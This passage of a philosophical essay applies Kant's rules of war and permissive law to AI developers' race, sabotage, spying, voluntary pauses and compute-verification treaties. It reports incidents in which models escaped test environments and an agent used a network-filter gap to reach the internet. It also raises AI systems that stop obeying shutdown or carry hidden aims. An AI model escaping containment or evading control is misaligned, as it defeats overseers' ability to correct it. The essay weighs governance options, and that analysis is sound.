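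### Prevention in section 56

Section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right* gives the proposal some support. It allows a state to act first against a neighbour that is arming or has become formidable, and Kant bases the balance of power on this idea. He is thinking of states that grow by acquiring territory, but a project that could give one state control of all the others is a greater threat than the acquisition of a province.

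Yet two years earlier, in the appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant had taken a different view. He considers a smaller state that plans to attack a neighbour for growing too powerful. Announcing the plan would bring on the danger sooner, because the stronger state would strike first. The plan therefore fails the publicity test. This resembles the worry that a threat of sabotage would make a state hurry.

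The two passages are hard to reconcile. Perhaps section 56 describes what states may do without wronging *each other* while they have no common law, and the appendix concerns whether such a policy could ever belong to a lawful order. Kant draws a similar distinction when he discusses the mistreated garrison. On this reading, an attack might still be wrong even though the menacing neighbour could not complain of it.

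Hendrycks and colleagues can point out that a deterrent threat, unlike a plan to attack, works only if the other side knows of it. It therefore seems to satisfy Kant's affirmative principle, that a policy which needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with right. But if publishing the threat made states race faster or hide their projects better, the threat would defeat its own purpose, as the smaller state's plan would.

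### Whether openness removes the treachery

Acts of sabotage can be dishonest even when the policy behind them is public. A government can say openly that it is prepared to turn a rival's engineers, but each engineer must still betray an employer who trusts her. Kant limits the means a state may use even against an unjust enemy, and announcing a forbidden means does not make it permissible. The table applies his rules to parts of the ladder, but its verdicts are inferences because he did not consider such cases.

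| Action | Open or secret | What Kant's rules suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing spies | Secret | Forbidden by section 57 |
| Sabotage by a bribed or blackmailed insider | Secret | Forbidden, as incitement to treason |
| Corrupting training data | Secret | Probably forbidden, as akin to poisoning |
| Declared cyberattack on a data centre | Open | Perhaps allowed as prevention |
| Declared missile attack on a data centre | Open | Perhaps allowed as prevention, with a much greater danger to life |

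So sabotage that a state openly threatens and carries out can escape the objection to treachery. But then Kant's rules forbid the actions least likely to kill anyone and may allow those most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks partly because some leave few visible signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. If a state could prevent a catastrophe by bribing one engineer or by bombing a building full of people, it would be hard to argue that the bombing was more honourable.

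Kant could answer that states have trouble confining themselves to the milder methods. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and assassins also killed several of the programme's scientists in attacks widely attributed to Israel. The case shows that governments willing to sabotage a project covertly may also be willing to kill the people who work on it, though it does not prove that the sabotage led to the killings.

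Covert sabotage can also create suspicion where no attack has occurred. Suppose 20% of training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is sabotaging its current run, which would certainly make it fail. If the run fails, the probability of sabotage rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36%.

The developer may then consider retaliating for what was most likely an accident.

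Kant's objection applies when an attacker exploits a relationship that people need to rely on, for example by turning a rival's employee or posing as a safety inspector. Secrecy alone is not treachery. Soldiers who raid a fuel depot at night hide their approach without abusing anyone's trust, and cutting off a data centre's electricity from outside might be similar.

None of this gives companies a right to sabotage one another. Kant's right of prevention belongs to states that have no court to protect them. A developer that disables a competitor's data centre commits a crime. If it believes the competitor is about to cause a disaster, it can warn the authorities. They may respond too slowly, especially when the competitor is abroad, but one company's fear is a poor basis for an attack that could start a conflict between governments.

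### The case for some spying

Kant's ban on spies is the most doubtful item on his list, because spying can create the confidence that article 6 is meant to protect. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few.

Human spies have reassured governments too. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for British intelligence, reported in 1983 that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a Western nuclear attack. Historians often credit his reports with helping to persuade Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan to treat Moscow less provocatively. His betrayal of the KGB probably made the world safer.

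In *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), the political philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that espionage is sometimes a duty. She holds that it is justified only as a means to protect people from violations of their fundamental rights, or from the risk of them. A government that may have to fight owes it to its own people, and to those it might wrongly attack, to find out whether a threat is real. If it can find out only by spying, refusing to spy risks their lives. Fabre also thinks that treason can sometimes be justified.

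Her argument could support an intelligence agency that tried to find out whether a foreign laboratory was losing control of its models, but hardly a company that copied a competitor's model to sell a cheaper one. A developer that stole a rival's safety records might claim to be protecting the public, but it would have to show that it could not get the facts from a regulator or an auditor and would not use what it learned to compete.

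The law of war is also more lenient than Kant. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow armies to use the measures necessary to obtain information about the enemy. An army that catches a spy in the act may put him on trial and punish him. But if he rejoins his own forces and is captured later, the army must treat him as a prisoner of war and may not punish him for the earlier spying.

Ripstein's account of treachery does little to support Kant's ban on spying. Nearly all states spy on one another and still make peace, so universal spying does not seem to rule peace out. Kant's other reason, that spying makes people unfit to be citizens, applies better to agents who live by deceit than to analysts who study satellite pictures. The strongest part of his ban may therefore concern corrupting people rather than gathering information.

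Spying does not always reassure. It may reveal that a rival is very close behind, which leads the front-runner to cut safety precautions in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Even good news reassures only the side that obtains it. If one government secretly learns that another has halted a dangerous project, it may relax, but the second government does not know that the first has relaxed and may go on preparing for an attack.

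### Inspection instead of betrayal

Agreed inspection can reassure both sides, because each knows what the other has seen. Two treaties allowed it without requiring anyone to betray an employer or a country. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 made one kind of spying legitimate, because the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that the other used, in keeping with international law, to check compliance. The Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for openness about AI, let states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory.

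Inspection cannot replace espionage entirely, because inspectors are less likely than spies to see what their hosts want to hide. In 1993 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency viewed American satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste. Without the photographs, the inspectors might not have known where to look. Satellites are less useful for monitoring AI, since a picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

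An inspection agreement also creates an opportunity for treachery. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to the communications of Iraqi security forces. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it did not let inspectors back until late 2002. By Kant's reasoning, spying through an inspection is worse than ordinary espionage because it exploits the arrangement that lets enemies do without spies.

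Companies can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to accept have the same sort of access as a bribed engineer would, but the company knows who they are and what they came to examine. If it redacts too much of their findings, its rivals will still have a reason to bribe an engineer.

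## Arms build-up, war debt and restraints that may be delayed

A developer has its best case for delaying restraint when the restraint is slowing down. If it slows down alone, it may lose the lead, and even perfect inspection might only confirm that its rivals had not slowed down too. Refusing to bribe a rival's engineer, by contrast, puts it at little disadvantage. Kant allowed states to delay disbanding armies, giving up war credit or freeing annexed territories, but he set stricter conditions than waiting for other states to do the same.

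### What a wide prohibition permits

Kant permits delay only to avoid haste that might damage the goal of the rule. He rules out endless delay by citing the emperor Augustus, who joked that bad debtors would pay on the Greek calends. The calends were the first day of a Roman month, and the Greeks had none, so the debts would never be paid.

In a footnote on "permissive laws", Kant explains why some restraints may be delayed. The term looks like a contradiction, since a law requires something and a permission leaves it optional. He answers that the law and the permission can apply to different things. Article 2, for example, forbids a ruler to acquire another state from now on, but lets him keep for a while a state he already holds, because public opinion accepted such titles when he acquired it.

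In the footnote, Kant also criticises ordinary statutes, which forbid something and then list exceptions as awkward cases come up. He wants the condition to be part of the rule from the start. Brecher (2025), in *Kant on Permissive Law*, infers that the reason for a prohibition also limits the permission. He compares this with a passage in which Kant lets an unjust constitution stand as long as sudden reform would bring anarchy, because a poor legal order is better than none, but requires the ruler to keep working on reforms in the meantime.

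These grounds include neither the burden on the ruler nor a neighbour's failure to act. On this reading, a neighbour's conduct matters only if it would make acting now defeat the rule's purpose.

### Whether the delay is a tolerated wrong

Scholars disagree about what a ruler does when he uses such a permission. Reinhard Brandt holds that the ruler does something wrong, which the law tolerates for a time because legal institutions could not otherwise come into being. Joachim Hruschka argues that Kant changed his mind between 1795 and 1797. In *Perpetual Peace*, a permissive law makes an exception to a prohibition. In the *Doctrine of Right*, on Hruschka's reading, it gives people a new legal power over actions that were morally indifferent before. For example, a person can oblige everyone else to keep off a field by being the first to occupy it. Ripstein has adopted this interpretation, according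 to Brecher.

Brecher rejects both views. Against Hruschka, he cites Kant's 1797 remark that an indifferent action would need no special law. They disagree partly about the German phrase *nicht allemal*. Hruschka reads it as "not always", so that some permissive laws do concern indifferent actions. Brecher reads it as "certainly not", which would mean that none do. Hruschka's translation is more literal, but Brecher makes the good point that Kant never says which indifferent actions would need permission. Brecher adds that claiming a field would have been wrong without the permission, since nobody may normally bind others by his own will alone.

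Brecher argues, against Brandt, that a single law cannot forbid an action and also allow people to break the ban. Kant writes that these permissions are not exceptions to the rule of right. So a ruler who delays within the conditions does nothing wrong, and other states may not force him to hurry.

Hruschka's thesis mainly affects Kant's theory of property, but the disagreement between Brandt and Brecher matters for developers. If Brandt is right, a developer that delays slowing down always has something to apologise for, whereas on Brecher's reading it has nothing to apologise for until the reason for delay disappears, and no excuse after that.

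### Standing armies and war credit

Kant argues under article 3 that an arms competition can make peace cost more than a short war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army costs 10 this year and its yearly cost rises by 2 because the neighbour keeps pace. Over five years the ruler spends 70. If a short war would cost 60 and end the threat for good, he would save money by starting it, so the army has become a cause of war. The argument assumes that rulers expect a war to end the competition, though wars often fail to do so.

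Kant also objects that paying men to kill or be killed treats them as machines in the hands of the state. He has no such objection to citizens who train voluntarily from time to time to defend their country. The objection has no obvious application to data centres, because it concerns the treatment of people.

Article 4 concerns a newer danger, easy credit for war, which Kant attributes to an ingenious "commercial people", meaning the British. A state can borrow far more than it could save because its creditors do not all ask for their money at once. The borrowing also stimulates trade, which delays the point at which taxes no longer cover the debt.

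Since the eventual bankruptcy will hurt states that borrowed nothing, Kant lets them form an alliance against the borrower and its measures. This is a little hard to reconcile with his permission to delay, which covers article 4 because it is a wide prohibition. He may mean that a borrower can take time to comply while its neighbours protect themselves.

### Computing power and borrowed money

AI developers compete in computing capacity somewhat as Kant's states competed in soldiers. OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and in November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned roughly $500 billion of combined capital spending for that year, much of it on data centres. Building less can look like a mistake, and the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*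 covered whether Anthropic was investing too little in computing, given how soon it expected very powerful AI.

Borrowing pays for part of this. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged another $27 billion through a joint venture for one data-centre site in Louisiana. In February 2026 Alphabet sold 100-year bonds, an extreme case of debt that creditors do not all call in at once. The totals have very probably grown since.

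Unlike an army, a data centre can earn revenue in peacetime. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion to more than $20 billion over the same two years in which its capacity grew almost tenfold. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to a $200 plan. Kant exempts borrowing for roads and grain stores from article 4, and borrowing to serve paying customers seems to qualify for the same exemption.

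The same chips can serve customers today and train a more dangerous model tomorrow. Kant's distinction was never perfectly clean, since roads can carry troops too, but a data centre can change its purpose overnight without anyone outside noticing. It makes more sense to judge how companies use their chips than whether they borrowed to buy them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. This would leave them free to serve customers, and is closer to Kant's distinction than a limit on borrowing would be.

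Kant thought money perhaps the most dependable of a state's weapons, and he remarked that a hoard of known size might invite an early attack. By his reasoning, AI developers' openness ought to make such an attack more likely, since large data centres are visible from space and companies that sell bonds to the public have to publish accounts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a similar worry about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. The comparison with Kant's hoard is imperfect, however, because a rival can see only how much capacity a developer has, which reveals little about what its models can do.

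### Whether slowing down may wait

Slowing down is more like disbanding an army than giving up assassins. A developer can do it gradually, and one that slowed suddenly and alone might lose the lead to a careless competitor. By analogy, restraint in speed seems to be a wide duty, which a developer may postpone while it works toward conditions in which everyone can slow down, though lying about its speed would still break a strict duty.

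A developer may delay a restraint only if slowing down is likely to make people less safe, and a loss of market share does not show this. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it dropped its commitment to pause, but said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Kant's footnote suggests a further limit. Under article 2, a ruler may keep the territory he has but may not acquire more. If the same distinction applies to article 3, a state may keep its army for now but not enlarge it, and a waiting developer may keep its present speed but not accelerate. Kant does not draw this distinction for armies. A state that refused to respond while its neighbour doubled its forces might be conquered. But under this limit each enlargement would need its own justification, not just a general remark about the neighbours. Duties to people outside the contest might require more than this in a particular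 case.

### When a pause serves self-interest

If pausing is in a developer's own interest, it has no need to wait for anyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when this is true for two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause. In their model, a racing state takes a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Its choice depends on four things:

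- how far ahead one state is
- how much the winner gains over the loser
- how uncertain it is that anybody can build superintelligence
- the cost *C* of losing control of it, where a safe victory is worth 1

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. Here, by contrast, the harm from a disaster, *C*, has no upper limit, and both states suffer it whichever one loses control.

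The model has four possible results. When *C* is low, both states race, even if both expect the race to end badly. When *C* is high enough, both pause. At values in between, each wants to do what the other does, as in the trust dilemma of *The Manhattan Trap*. If one state is well ahead, a fourth result is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

A simplified version shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose that the two states are equal, a racer always beats a state that pauses, the winner takes everything, and each racer adds an independent 15% risk. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth 0.5, so a state should pause once *C* exceeds about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28*C* and pausing is worth −0.15*C*, so the threshold rises to about 2.8. The last column repeats the calculation assuming the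 loser still gets 30% of the value of winning.

| Best policy for a selfish state | *C* if the winner takes everything | *C* if the loser gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Race whatever the rival does | Below 2.3 | Below 1.3 |
| Do what the rival does | 2.3 to 2.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Pause whatever the rival does | Above 2.8 | Above 1.7 |

"We will pause if they do" is the right policy only in the middle row, which covers a narrow range. In the top row, neither state would keep an agreement that nobody enforced. In the bottom row, a state has no reason to wait for its rival. A developer that gives its rivals' conduct as its only reason for not pausing is therefore also making a claim about how bad losing control would be, and should be willing to defend it.

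Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a moratorium, but that the room is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and government statements. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the KU Leuven Chair Ethics and AI's summary of the paper, says current investment levels suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. It also concedes that problems of trust and verification could prevent a moratorium even if both sides wanted one.

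The trend is less clear than the evidence about public fear suggests. In the same model, states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, and progress in 2026 has presumably made them more confident. The model is also about states, and a company that considers only its shareholders' interests will give *C* a much lower value than a government should.

### Amodei's waiting period

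In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he proposed a law to slow them down. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer.

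Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). This has the form of a wide duty, since the company does part of what it recommends and asks for a law that would make the rest safe to do.

Critics object mainly to the size of that part. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the six-week training delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both estimates come from models made by his group, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent.

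The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations, that adds up to 120 days. The waits would have to be several times as long to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

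Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. The complaint matters for the permission to delay because, if Amodei is wrong about how safely companies can build AI, a slightly slower race does not serve the purpose.

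Anthropic could reply that it would fall behind OpenAI if it alone adopted the longer wait. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a developer that waited 60 days each time instead of 14 would reach superintelligence about three months later, and Anthropic has no such lead over OpenAI. For this to be the kind of reason Kant accepts, Anthropic would have to show that OpenAI would use the lead less safely than Anthropic would.

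Lifland also proposes a conditional policy, but he would put the restraint before the condition. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows, so only an international agreement can provide the time. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

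### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped training its most capable models without any agreement with its rivals. It announced the first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also mentions early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

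The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. An AI agent had used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and decided never to restart the training run involved. It kept ChatGPT and its other public services running.

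OpenAI's condition for resuming depended on its own safeguards, not on its rivals. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". When it resumed, it barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Models at Anthropic had also broken out of test environments, and according to 北京商报 the company suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

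These pauses disprove the claim that a leading developer cannot stop unless its rivals do, but they do not show that one could stop for a year. An eleven-day pause was a small sacrifice for OpenAI, which also had selfish reasons to fix a leak in its own laboratory. Its leaders seem to think that longer restraint would require other laboratories to join. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the same month that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought laboratories might have to slow down as monitoring became less reliable.

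### Telling "not yet" from "never"

A developer that says "not yet" may mean "never", and at first nobody else can tell. Time helps. Suppose that outsiders are 70% sure a developer is sincere, and that a sincere developer has a 20% chance in each quarter of finding a real opportunity to slow down and taking it. An insincere one never does. If two years pass and nothing happens, the probability that the developer is sincere falls to

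(0.70 × 0.80⁸) / (0.70 × 0.80⁸ + 0.30) ≈ 28%.

Two years is a long time in AI, so outsiders need evidence they can check sooner. Kant's conditions suggest that a developer acting in good faith should be able to say what it is waiting for, precisely enough that others will know when it has happened. While it waits, it should also be doing whatever would not defeat the purpose, helping to bring about the condition it is waiting for, and not adding to the problem. The table compares two developers on these points.

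| Evidence of good faith | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Says what it is waiting for | A law with a wait of 60 to 90 days | Collective action by laboratories, with government help |
| Does what it can alone | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay in training | Two short pauses |
| Helps to bring the condition about | Proposed principles for a law; accepts embedded evaluators | Promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon" |
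| Avoids speeding up | No; METR estimates that its models were improving about twice as fast as before | Apparently not; its pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, promises proposals "soon". A date would have been better, since "soon" allows the kind of indefinite delay Augustus joked about. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, is more specific. It says that companies should have to document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) before continuing it. Outsiders could check this if the company published the documents, or at least let an auditor confirm that they existed on the day training continued.

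A developer should also announce the end of a pause as promptly as its beginning. OpenAI's second pause ended on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, and Reuters reported it the next day in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on the news could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in effect.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Neither company has refrained from accelerating, which would be much better evidence of sincerity than publishing principles or waiting 14 days, because they would have to give up far more. Each could say that the other's acceleration forced its own, and both might be telling the truth. If so, each should be willing to make a specific public offer, such as a 60-day wait that begins once the other accepts the same wait and lets an auditor verify it. Competition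 law may make them hesitate, but they could address the offer to the government and ask it to impose the wait on both.

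## Actions that would make a later agreement impossible

A developer that waits for its rivals to agree before slowing down has to keep an agreement possible. Under section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right*, states may fight only on principles that always leave them a way out of the state of nature. Kant used this rule mainly against treachery, but an act can make a later agreement impossible without deceiving anybody, as when a company openly publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

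### Four questions about a planned act

Section 57 is too general to apply directly, since nearly everything a developer does affects what its rivals will later accept. Four questions, which are inferred from the rule and do not appear in Kant's text, make it easier to apply.

1. Which future agreement does the act threaten?
2. What has to be true for the parties to make and keep that agreement?
3. Would the act end that condition for good, so that nobody could restore it in time?
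4. Would a less final act serve the same purpose?

If an act would permanently remove a condition that a later agreement depends on, and no other agreement could serve the same purpose, the rule forbids the act even when no milder one would achieve the developer's aim. Whether a milder act is available matters most when the damage is possible but not certain, because a developer with a safer alternative has no good reason to run the risk.

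A company might want to delete its records of past training runs to save on storage. But a later agreement might limit further training according to how much each company has already done, which would require a reliable record of that training. The company should keep the records, because nobody could recreate them and cheaper storage would solve the cost problem.

Even if every advance rules out some agreements, developers may still be able to enter a lawful condition, which is the possibility Kant was protecting. Ten years ago, they could still have agreed never to build a model that writes working software. Nobody can make that agreement now, but developers can still agree on what such models may do and who may use them.

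### Releasing a dangerous model's weights

Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Governments might later want to restrict access to the model, but they could do so only if somebody controlled every copy. In June, export controls cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable, but no government could cut off access to a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded, and a promise to delete those weights would be almost impossible to check.

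Publishing a model's weights also weakens agreements about training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty against large-scale training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and limits further training of an existing model to 10²³. The second limit is presumably lower because improving a capable model takes much less computing than building one. Once a capable model's weights are public, anyone can start from that model instead of building their own.

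The best argument for publishing is that the ability will spread anyway. In early December, the strongest open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed ones, so a developer that publishes today may bring the danger forward by only a few months. Publication also lets independent researchers study the model and makes it harder for a few companies to control a technology that everybody needs. Even Anthropic, which objects strongly to copying, says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026).

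These are good reasons to publish most models, but they are weaker for the one that helps people make viruses. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to do so soon, the prediction comes true only because they all act on it. A delay of a few months can also matter a great deal to people preparing a defence.

Some dangers from a published model are easier to remedy than others. If the model can find flaws in software, defenders can use it to find and repair them. If it can help someone design a pathogen, people cannot become immune as quickly as software can be patched. A developer that is unsure which kind of danger it faces can give selected researchers supervised access and decide later whether to publish, since it cannot withdraw a model after publishing it.

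### Development that outruns inspection

Suppose outside inspectors need 60 days to examine a new model. If the developer produces one every 90 days, the inspectors finish each before the next arrives. If AI systems take over the research and produce one every 30 days, two newer models exist by the time the inspectors finish the first, and they can examine only six of the twelve models produced in a year. An agreement that relied on their findings would mostly concern models the developer had already replaced.

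Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI systems is already falling behind what they can do. Taylor set up the American government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company, which may have a commercial interest in the matter. He wants public, standardised tests that people can run during development.

A developer could reply that AI can speed up inspection too. Taylor mentions an OpenAI system that produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and if checking an AI model were also much easier than building one, fast development would do little harm to inspection. So far it is not, because nobody can prove that a model has no hidden aims. AI inspectors might help, but a rival would hardly trust inspectors that the developer had built.

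A developer that hands research to AI systems can at first reverse that decision by stopping and letting the inspectors catch up, provided that it has kept records and its staff still control the systems. The decision becomes irreversible if the systems no longer stop when told to, or if nobody can reconstruct how they built their successors. Automating research only as fast as the company can record and explain it would be easier to reverse. Amodei wants a law to impose waits of 60 to 90 days, which would also give the inspectors in this example enough time.

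### What verification would have to establish

Each party to an agreement on AI development would worry that the others were cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking into four parts. The table gives the main methods for each, with one known gap.

| What inspectors have to establish | Main methods | A known gap |
|---|---|---|
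| The developer trained and ran its models as it declared | Rerunning a sample of the declared work | A cheat might design code and data to fool the check |
| The models pass the tests that the agreement requires | Repeating the tests on hardware that both sides trust | A model can pass an agreed test and still be dangerous |
| Its known data centres did no undeclared work | Logs on the chips, network taps, power meters | Power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
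| It has no hidden data centres | Satellites, electricity records, chip sales, informants | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. In 2025, they expected that cheats could get around all three until researchers solved a long list of problems. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but they may fail if everybody who knows of a violation is loyal and lies well. National intelligence would also involve using spies, which Kant wanted to ban.

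Engineers have since begun to build some of the technical tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which taps the network of a single rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes work to check it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electrical current a chip draws, including some made while training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust, though the design is still only schematic.

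These tools are a long way from supporting a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Software has recognised AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Ansari thinks it is enough for the devices to reveal tampering, even if they cannot prevent it.

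Simpler measures could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that within two years, rival states could jointly monitor everything that enters and leaves a data centre. The START nuclear treaty provides a precedent. Inspectors would also install cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips.

How hard an agreement is to verify depends on its terms. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking which models run is probably easier, but it suits a pause on all training. Lui warns against relying on it alone, because checking training limits would let some training continue.

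For a limit on research, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log all their computing work and publish how much goes to each purpose. In their example, a company that slows down cuts research on capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%. They concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but think that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that is a share of all the company's computing, it is still a lot. For OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, it would be 114 megawatts.

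### Hidden data centres and falling limits

Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure a site's size in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough for satellites to see. A site with 1,000 has the sort of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. If the owner hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

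Whether this matters depends on the limit. Suppose each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, which is realistic. A site with 1,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days, in a building that satellites would probably overlook. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that ban only training above 10²⁷ operations. Even 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach that limit.

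A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it will not stay adequate. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide. This makes the objection that every advance closes some options harder to answer. No single advance would make a verified agreement impossible, but years of ordinary progress might, and a test applied to one act at a time would miss that cumulative effect.

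The parties could slow this process by tracking chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further work, and that number could grow with every year that passes without a register.

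### Building so that nobody can check

A developer could deliberately make its compliance impossible to confirm, for example by scattering chips across unregistered sites or keeping no record of what the chips do. The best defence of this is security, because thieves can use logs and inspection points, and a state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres. Kant's rules against treachery also do not require disclosure.

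A developer can keep information secret without destroying it. For example, it can encrypt its logs and decrypt them only if a later agreement requires it. It can also leave room in a new data centre for monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some of these devices to existing chips, so building a data centre without them would make a later agreement more expensive but not impossible.

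A data centre's owner can switch it off even if nobody can tell what it is computing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort.

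A known data centre that nobody can monitor makes an agreement more disruptive, because it would have to be shut down and its customers would lose their services too. A hidden data centre is worse, since nobody can confirm that it is off. By this reasoning, section 57 forbids hiding chips from any future inspection and destroying records that a later agreement would need, but it allows ordinary secrecy about what a known data centre does.

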